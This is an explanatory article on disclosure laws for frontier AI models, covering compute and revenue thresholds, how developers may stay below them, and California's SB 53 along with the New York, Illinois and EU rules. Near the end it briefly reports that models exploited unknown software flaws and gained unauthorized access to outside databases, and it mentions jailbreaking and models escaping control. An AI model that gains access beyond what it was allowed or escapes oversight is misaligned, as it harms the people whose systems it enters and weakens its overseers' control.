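# Disclosure duties before the release of frontier AI models, and how their thresholds are avoided

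## Disclosure before release, tiers and thresholds

A duty to disclose before release obliges the maker of a product to publish or file certain information before anyone outside the company can use it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that American law has hundreds of disclosure rules, in fields from securities to health and safety. In the last few years legislators have written such rules for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, in the European Union's AI Act and in state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The developer has to describe a model's risks and the precautions it has taken, and the heaviest duties apply only to models or companies above a certain size. A developer close to such a threshold has a reason to stay under it. How many do, and by what means, depends a good deal on how legislators define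 the threshold.

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined "frontier AI" as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, for example by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute and suggested, as a rough substitute, starting with models whose training takes a very large amount of computing. Legislators adopted this substitute, and the US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

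### Disclosure, licensing and incident reporting

Under a pure disclosure duty, a developer may release a model without anyone's permission once it has truthfully published and filed the required documents on time, even if they describe a serious risk. A licensing regime makes release unlawful until an authority permits it. Anderljung and colleagues treat the two as separate tools: disclosure lets regulators see what developers are doing, while licensing is one way to enforce safety standards.

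Licensing also requires much more from the state. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), lists as requirements a dedicated agency and either clear eligibility criteria or standards for pre-market testing, which it estimates would take months, if not years, to set up. US politics also disfavor licensing. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and according to a Hoover Institution paper, the order's text rules out reading it as authorization for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

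Incident reporting starts later, when something has gone wrong. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that several of the US measures allow 15 days for a report, and 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. A developer whose models cause no incidents has almost nothing to report. By contrast, a developer knows months ahead that it will face the burden of disclosure before release, so it has time to plan around it.

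Most of these duties begin when a developer deploys a model by making it available for third parties to use. Each law defines deployment in its own way, and the definition may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

Disclosure is appealing partly because it is easy to enact. Guha and colleagues point out that the company collects the information, and that officials can demand whatever is "material" without understanding the finer points of how a model works. Disclosure also requires less agreement among legislators, who might never agree to ban police use of facial recognition but may still agree that police departments should say when they use it. Disclosure rules are harder to carry out once enacted, because officials have to know what to ask for and have to check the answers. Some answers may not exist, since a developer cannot say with much confidence before release what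 effects a model will have.

### Three documents and their readers

The laws and bills rely mainly on three kinds of document. The first is a transparency report, often called a "model card" or "system card", which the developer publishes for a single model before or at release. It typically describes the model's purpose, its test results and the risks the developer found. Its readers are businesses that may build on the model, outside researchers, journalists and rival developers.

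A frontier AI framework is a company-wide document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk across all its frontier models, and what it will do when a risk becomes too high. All nine schemes in the CSIS comparison contain a duty or promise to write and publish one, though often with sensitive passages removed. Few customers will read it, but officials, journalists and worried employees can use it to check whether the company follows its own rules.

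The third document is a confidential filing that only a public body sees. Guha and colleagues call a scheme "registration" if information goes to the government and "disclosure" if it goes to the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, gives the reasons for publishing some information and filing the rest confidentially. Developers can publish general facts about a model's risks without harming security, but they should handle specific vulnerabilities with care, and commercially sensitive material can go to the government at little risk if the government keeps it safe. The value of a filing then depends on a small number of officials with the skill to read it.

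Even in finance, it is unsettled whether disclosure changes anything without enforcement. Guha and colleagues cite a 2013 study of international accounting rules by Christensen, Hail and Leuz, which found benefits mainly in places that tightened enforcement at the same time. They also cite a 2019 study of hedge funds by Honigsberg, who found benefits without enforcement where the readers were sophisticated. Some software firms can analyze an AI model's test report in detail, but a great many ordinary users will never open one.

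### Why legislators count computation

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, as it processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as a multiplication. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares the total to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Training compute is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which at 312 trillion operations per second completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 50,000 such chips would need more than ten weeks to reach 10^26 operations, and they would usually take longer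 because real chips rarely run at full speed.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use training compute mainly because it easily, if imperfectly, identifies models of concern in advance. Large training runs cost so much that developers plan them carefully and know approximately how much compute they will use before they start. Developers can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and can count its users only after release, so a duty that must apply before release cannot depend on the number of users.

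Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a legislator can use a compute threshold to exempt small developers without naming them. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and one a tenth the size $7 million, excluding staff and any computing beyond the main run. But a fixed threshold will in time reach much smaller firms, because computing is getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. On that trend, the $70 million run would cost about half as much by the middle of 2026.

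A third advantage is that outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle, because the companies that rent out computing power can see how much a customer uses. The public is less able to check. CSIS, relying on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Sexton, also relying on Epoch AI, reports at least 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. The gap between these counts suggests that nobody outside the companies should be very confident about which models exceed a threshold.

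Compute is a crude measure of danger, as those who defend its use admit. More compute tends to lower a model's training error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only as a first filter and to base a developer's duties on closer tests of ability. Bommasani and colleagues likewise advise against using compute alone. People also disagree about which computation to count.

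An entity-based trigger is a threshold on the developer's revenue or spending, while a model-based trigger is a threshold on a single model's compute or capability. Revenue is hard to hide and gives some indication of who can afford to comply. But Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size, because small firms can build influential models (they give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example) and a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Some laws combine entity-based and model-based triggers. A law must also specify whose products it covers. Under a market-access trigger, it applies to anyone who offers a model in the jurisdiction, wherever the developer has its offices.

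### Tiers and the notch

A tier is a group of developers or models that share the same duties, and thresholds determine which tier a developer or model falls into. Tiers are common in regulation. Bommasani and colleagues mention an American workplace safety rule that partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs, and a banking rule that reserves the closest supervision for banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

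The case for tiers and thresholds is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. However many customers a company has, it needs lawyers to read the statute, people to run the tests and write them up, and someone to answer for the result. A cost that is trivial for a large company may ruin a start-up. Stanford HAI raises this concern about licensing, which could concentrate the market in a few rich firms, and adds that many such concerns also apply to disclosure.

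Exempting small models creates a different problem, because a developer that could go slightly over the threshold may earn more by staying just under it. In an invented example, a law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and requires documents that cost $5 million for each model above it, whatever the model's size. A model just under the threshold would earn $100 million after all other costs, and each extra 10 percent of compute would add $3 million. A developer with enough chips to go 10 percent over would earn $103 million but keep only $98 million after paying for the documents, so it stays under the threshold and keeps $100 million. A rival with enough chips to go 50 percent over would earn $115 million and keep $110 million, so it goes ahead. On these figures, any developer that could go less than about 17 percent over the threshold does better by staying under it.

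Economists call this kind of threshold a notch. The whole cost of the duty arrives at once, so a developer can gain by staying just below the threshold. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, a review of research on how people and firms respond to such thresholds, distinguishes notches from kinks, where only the slope changes. An income tax bracket is a kink, since the higher rate applies only to income above it. If the documents in the example had cost nothing at the threshold and $1 million more for every 10 percent beyond it, the first developer would have kept $102 million by using all its chips. A disclosure duty is hard to phase in like this, because a developer either has to write a transparency report or does not. Legislators can instead replace one large step with several smaller ones, requiring short documents at a low threshold and longer ones at higher thresholds. Developers would then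 gain less by staying below any one threshold, but there would be more thresholds to monitor.

Researchers disagree about how big the step is in practice. Bommasani and colleagues think publication is less of a burden than it seems, because developers already produce much of the information for their own use. Guha and colleagues observe that companies under disclosure laws often spend huge amounts of time and money on reporting. Both could be true of different companies. A large developer with a testing department may already have most of the information, while a firm that has just reached the threshold may have none of it.

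If a notch affects firms' behavior, many firms should sit just below it and few just above. The excess below the line, compared with the number expected without the rule, is called bunching. Detecting it requires a large number of firms. Too few models exceed 10^26 operations to run a statistical test on AI developers now, though Sexton cites a projection of 239 such models by 2030.

### Four ways to end up below a line

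Suppose a regulator learns that a developer's new model took 0.99 × 10^26 operations. From the figure alone nobody can tell why.

The developer may have stayed below the threshold by using less compute than its chips allowed and accepting a weaker product. This is lawful. The public doesn't get the disclosure documents, but the harm is limited because the model they would have described is less powerful. Heim and Koessler argue that, with the same training method, less compute means less capability and so less risk.

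The developer may instead have become more efficient and reached the same capability with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress, not circumvention, and it would continue without the law. Even so, a model as capable as those the legislators had in mind now escapes the disclosure duty. Tighter drafting would not fix this, but lowering the compute threshold or adding a capability test might.

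Threshold gaming means arranging size, measurement, corporate structure or release so that the disclosure duty does not apply, while the activity stays much the same. A developer might leave a stage of training out of its compute total, or divide the work between two companies. This is lawful if the statute's wording allows it, and the remedy is to write better definitions.

The last possibility is that the developer broke the law by reporting a figure below the true one. Other offenders report nothing. They are hard to find where companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, because an outsider cannot tell whether a silent company is exempt or in breach. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on this problem, called "null compliance", under an earlier AI law in New York. So few firms came forward that the law may not have had its intended effect. The remedy for these violations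 is inspection and penalties, and redrafting the threshold would do little.

A cluster of firms below a line is therefore weak evidence of gaming until someone has looked at what the firms actually did.

### The comparison with securities

Securities regulation provides the longest record of how firms respond to thresholds like these. A company that wants to sell securities to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The statement describes the business, its finances and its risks, and includes the prospectus, which goes to investors. SEC staff can ask for corrections, and the company cannot complete sales until the statement takes effect, but the SEC does not judge whether the shares are worth buying. The law also allows some sales without registration, called exempt offerings, under certain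 conditions. For companies already on the market, several duties depend on the public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. These rules closely resemble the AI laws, which also require documents in advance, involve no official verdict on the product, and impose lighter duties below a threshold. Companies have had decades to respond to the securities rules, and economists can count the resulting filings. The two systems differ more in who reads the disclosures. Guha and colleagues set out the sceptics' view that disclosure works in the securities market because shareholders with money at stake can sue over false statements, analysts turn dense filings into prices, and buyers can easily put their money elsewhere.

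## California's SB 53, with the New York and Illinois laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the first of the three state laws on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois followed with laws that share its compute threshold and most of its duties, so California's choices about where each duty begins now matter outside the state too.

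### Two thresholds and two sets of duties

SB 53 combines a model-based trigger with an entity-based one. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a page on a legislation-tracking site, reproduces the full statute. The operations that count toward its 10^26 threshold include those used in the original training run and in any later changes the developer makes to the model, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

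A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much compute. A company can therefore come under the law on the day a training run begins, before it has a model to describe. A firm that adjusts someone else's frontier model with a little extra training has not used that much compute itself, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer.

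A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any business counts, so an oil company that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer even if it had never sold AI.

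| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report for each deployed frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
| Published frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
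| Ban on retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty set by the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic transparency report has seven items, and a developer could write it in an afternoon. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but it doesn't have to cover how dangerous the model is.

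A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did for that model under its framework. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Bad medical advice from a chatbot would not qualify, even if it harmed more than 50 people.

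The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer recognizes dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures unreleased models against theft and how it handles risks from its own internal use. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, but a developer violates the law if it doesn't follow the approach it describes. This gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to outside testing of every model risks a fine if it skips one, and it can avoid most of that risk by committing only to "consider" outside testing. A company can weaken its framework later, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons.

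Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

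### When a report falls due

The transparency report is due when the developer deploys a model, which under SB 53 means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Offering the model as a paid online service counts, as does publishing its files for download. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so outside testers can work on it before the report is due. Use within the company does not count either, so a developer can postpone the report by using a model only internally.

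A developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it can release the report and the model at the same time. Unlike in a public offering of shares, no official reads the report first and there is no waiting period.

A developer must also publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. This duty matters in practice because companies often improve a model after release instead of training a new one. The statute does not define the phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Every large developer therefore writes its own definition. Smaller frontier developers have the same reporting duty but do not need a framework, so they have no definition to follow.

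### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a false statement that the act forbids, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company that has just passed the revenue threshold, one maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a report that is 30 days late might be one violation or 30.

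The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A company with a frontier model and less than $500 million in revenue must publish the basic report and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. The Attorney General might try to pursue it under a general statute, such as California's unfair competition law. The company is more clearly exposed to lawsuits from its own staff. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over missing documents but that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. This protection covers employees of any frontier developer, large or not, whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

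### Three invented developers

Suppose a start-up called Alder has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $80 million last year. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. Its own tests show that the model gives useful help to someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. Alder can leave this out of its transparency report, because the seven required items do not include test results. The law bars Alder from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but does not require it to say anything about that risk. Passing the compute threshold places so little burden on Alder that it has almost no reason to train a smaller model to avoid the law.

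Birch has revenue of $5 billion and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, 10 percent short of the threshold. It has no duties under SB 53, so it doesn't have to publish a report or a framework, or report incidents. If it then spends another 1.1 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26 and Birch takes on both sets of duties at once, which is the largest jump in duties in the law. The cost of writing the documents is probably trivial for a company of Birch's size, so if it did stop at 9 × 10^25 because of SB 53, it would more likely be to keep its test results from rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers.

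Cedar, with revenue of $2 billion, is training a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations. If Cedar was not a frontier developer before, starting the run makes it one, so it must already have a published framework when training begins. If its staff use the finished model internally and assess the catastrophic risks of doing so, Cedar files a summary with the Office of Emergency Services. When it releases the model, it publishes the seven basic items and the risk summaries, all of which can go in a system card. Cedar then releases a cheaper model that took 5 × 10^25 operations. This model needs no transparency report, because the duty applies only to a frontier developer's frontier models.

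Alder's model is more than twice as large as Birch's by compute and may be just as dangerous as Cedar's, yet only Cedar has to tell the public anything about danger. California's legislators knowingly accepted this. They acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

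There is already some evidence of risk below the compute threshold. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, found that the threshold would not have covered the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found those models far more vulnerable than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking and jailbreaking, in which an attacker takes over a model or gets it to ignore its safety rules. The comparison shows that a model's compute is a poor guide to how well its safeguards work. It does not show that DeepSeek's models posed catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them, because a model can be vulnerable to such attacks without being able to cause mass casualties.

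### The lag in the revenue test

SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company can become very large before they apply. Suppose a company called Dogwood has trained a frontier model and its revenue grows by 15 percent a month. It takes in about $350 million in 2027 and $1.9 billion in 2028.

Dogwood's monthly revenue, multiplied by twelve, passes $500 million in October 2027. Its total revenue for 2028 passes $500 million in June. But the law uses the previous year's revenue, which was $350 million in 2027, so Dogwood does not become a large frontier developer until January 1, 2029, when it is earning about $300 million a month. Any frontier model it releases in 2028 needs only the seven-item report.

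This matters more the faster a company grows, because it can become larger before the duties apply. A company whose revenue rises by 20 percent a year would still be fairly close to the threshold when the duties began to apply, but AI companies have grown much faster than that.

The revenue threshold also misses companies that rely on investment rather than sales. A laboratory with billions of dollars to spend and nothing to sell remains below the threshold indefinitely, unless a company with high revenue controls it. A minority investor without control is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count. If a large company buys the laboratory outright, the laboratory probably becomes a large frontier developer immediately, because the buyer's revenue for the previous year then counts.

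The advantage of testing the previous year's revenue is that once a company has closed its accounts, it knows which duties it will have until the following December and can plan its releases accordingly. A test based on current revenue could change a company's duties halfway through a training run. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses a monthly test instead. California's statute has no grace period, so Dogwood would need a published framework on January 1, 2029, possibly before its accountants had finished adding up its 2028 revenue, though a company growing that fast would have expected the deadline.

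### How the bill changed

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (July 16, 2025), the earlier bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a means of shutting a model down, and assess and safeguard each model, subject to outside audit, before releasing it. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee the industry. Newsom vetoed the bill, agreeing that California should act before a catastrophe but objecting to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

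He then convened the working group behind the 2025 report on frontier AI policy, in which Bommasani and colleagues based their principles on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a later Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the idea. The state trusts developers to design their own methods of managing risk, because they hold much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies then get the power to check the companies' claims.

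SB 53, as passed by the legislature, relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. When the bill reached the Assembly committee in July 2025, it had a single threshold, under which anyone who had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" with the full set of duties. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups. It also added annual third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, but delayed them until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow.

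By September 11, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill again, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The bill no longer required audits or protected contractors as whistleblowers. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use instead of publishing the assessments. The committee attributed these changes to opposition. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported for the San Francisco Public Press that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the trade association Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

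The revisions also changed the incentives around the compute threshold. Under the July text, a developer with one model above 10^26 operations owed a transparency report for every new foundation model, including smaller ones. The enacted September text excluded models below the threshold. A company that already has one frontier model can therefore avoid a report on its next one by holding it at 9 × 10^25 operations, which would have gained it nothing under the July text.

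The September text was stricter on the smallest companies than the committee's July amendments, which would have exempted every developer with revenue under $100 million. The enacted law requires the basic report from all frontier developers, but this duty is so light that the jump in requirements at $500 million is nearly as large as it would be without it.

CSIS compared frontier AI measures and found the same pattern across the states: the more demanding bills failed, and more modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* regards that modesty as a strength because it leaves room for experiment while still giving the state data on risks as they emerge. This is a reasonable defense of the disclosure duties, but it does less to justify dropping the audits, which would have tested the quality of the data.

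### Who can move the thresholds

The July text would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, with a first revision due by January 1, 2027, and further revisions every year. If the Attorney General concluded that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could not add them by regulation and had to report to the legislature instead.

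The enacted law grants no such power. Instead, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. In November 2026, Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers still listed which companies the law should cover among the design choices California faces as implementation begins.

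LawAI, a legal research group, had advised the working group to recommend periodic reviews and a capable body to carry out the updates, with the information and expertise it needed. California adopted the reviews, but its reviewer can only advise. A fixed threshold needs updating fairly often, and annual legislation is a slow way to do it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027, compared with a handful in mid-2026. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition will burden relatively benign models.

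The statute also requires the department to consider whether a developer could determine before training or deployment that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders could verify it. These criteria favor thresholds based on compute and revenue. A capability test would track the danger the legislature had in mind more closely, but the department would have to explain how developers could predict the result.

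### The first year

After SB 53 took effect, the Office of Emergency Services had still not released its official reporting system and offered contact details on its website in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers. The guide also advised lawyers to decide for themselves what it means to "discover" an incident, since the statute doesn't define the word even though discovery starts the 15-day reporting period. In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness, in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

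SB 53 changed little about what some companies published. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that Anthropic was already voluntarily releasing detailed system and risk assessments. It expected the law to make more difference to laboratories such as xAI that had not followed best practices. In May 2026, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the California, New York and Illinois requirements together.

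In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore called for safeguards against the model escaping human control, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods.

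The disagreement is about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote. Such disputes are to be expected under a law that lets companies set their own standards and then fines them for falling short. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but it contains no such excuse for departing from a framework. Only the Attorney General can bring the question to court. Disclosure still had some effect without officials, because outsiders could compare the company's published promises with what it had published about the model.

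They could not have checked whether the published test results were true. The main complaint in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) is that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The compute threshold has the same weakness, because officials have no routine occasion to ask a company for its total if it hasn't reported one.

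From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Neither may identify companies. Until these official figures appear, the evidence on SB 53 consists largely of the documents that developers chose to write and readers' comments on them.

Two assessments from late 2026 approve of the approach, with different degrees of reservation. In October, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November, Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers called SB 53 "a critical first step" and wanted California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents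 and to build up its capacity to evaluate models. They added that some risks had become real since the law passed, as models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

One of the Carnegie report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. These connections probably make the report better informed about implementation, and they are also relevant when weighing its recommendation to build on the existing law.

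### What New York and Illinois do differently

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office could in principle question developers routinely, which is nobody's job in California.

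Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on July 6, 2026, and uses the same two thresholds as California's law. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, most of the law's duties, including the framework and the transparency reports, take effect on January 1, 2028. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk starts a year earlier, as does the annual disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its points of contact. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York.

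The main difference is that Illinois restores the audit requirement that California dropped. It is the first state to require an annual independent audit of whether a large frontier developer follows its own safety framework. The developer publishes a redacted summary, and the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. OpenAI endorsed the bill, which suggests that at least one large developer did not consider the cost of audits a serious obstacle. Wiener has predicted that audits could return in California under its next governor.

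Each law applies to developers outside its state if people in the state can use their models. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), each also allows developers to satisfy certain state duties by complying with any substantially equivalent federal standards. In California, this option covers incident reports but not transparency reports or frameworks.

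An auditor under the Illinois law will find it as hard as anyone else to hold a company to a vague framework. More fundamentally, only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, so a company that has miscounted its compute and wrongly believes its models are below 10^26 operations will not have one to correct the mistake.

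## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many more models than the American state laws. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and a lighter set begins at about 10^23. Neither set depends on revenue, so a start-up owes the same documents as Google for a model of the same size. The Act also lets officials apply the heaviest duties to an individual model below the upper threshold or exempt one above it, which nobody can do under SB 53.

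The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office but could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2, 2026. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Two tiers of model

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers can't easily check their models against that definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice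 can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Commission set the lower tier's threshold at 10^23 operations because that is the amount typically used to train a model with about a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It had first proposed 10^22, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, and raised the figure after a public consultation. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, a training run of 10^23 operations would cost only about $70,000, so the lower tier still covers quite small companies.

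A developer gains little by keeping training just below 10^23 operations, because the figure is only a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. An unusually versatile model trained with fewer operations is still general-purpose, while a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not.

The upper tier consists of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. Systemic risk covers much more than catastrophic risk in SB 53. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists examples such as easier development of biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models, but also harmful discrimination and disinformation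 at scale.

The duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever that company has its offices. Placing a model on the market includes offering it as an online service, putting its files up for download or building it into an app. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. California's law leaves out this case, so a company that keeps its best model in-house to run its customer business could owe documents under the AI Act but no transparency report under California's law.

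### The documents and their readers

| Document | Which models | Reader | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | All general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities, on request | From market entry, with updates |
| Information on capabilities and limits | All general-purpose models | Companies that build the model into their products | From market entry, with updates |
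| Policy for complying with copyright law | All general-purpose models | No fixed reader | Throughout the model's life |
| Summary of training content | All general-purpose models | The public | From market entry |
| Notice that the model exceeds or will exceed the threshold | Models above 10^25 operations | Commission | Within two weeks |
| Reports of serious incidents | Models with systemic risk | AI Office | After an incident |
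| Safety and Security Framework, and a Model Report for each model | Models with systemic risk whose providers follow the Code of Practice | AI Office | Model Report before market entry |

Providers in the upper tier must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against theft and cyberattack. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there.

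Of the documents in the table, the Act requires providers to publish only the summary of training content, which mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a provider has used their work. Information about danger goes to officials, who must keep trade secrets confidential. California makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, so an outsider may learn more about a model's risks from a document written for California than from anything the EU's Act requires providers to publish. The Commission must, however, publish a list of the models with systemic risk, the Act's upper tier.

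Providers of open-source models are exempt from having to prepare technical documentation, supply information to other companies and appoint a representative. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, publish its parameters, and not charge for it. The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk. Crossing the 10^25 threshold therefore adds more duties for an open-source developer than for others, because it takes on the upper tier's duties and also loses its exemptions from the lower tier's.

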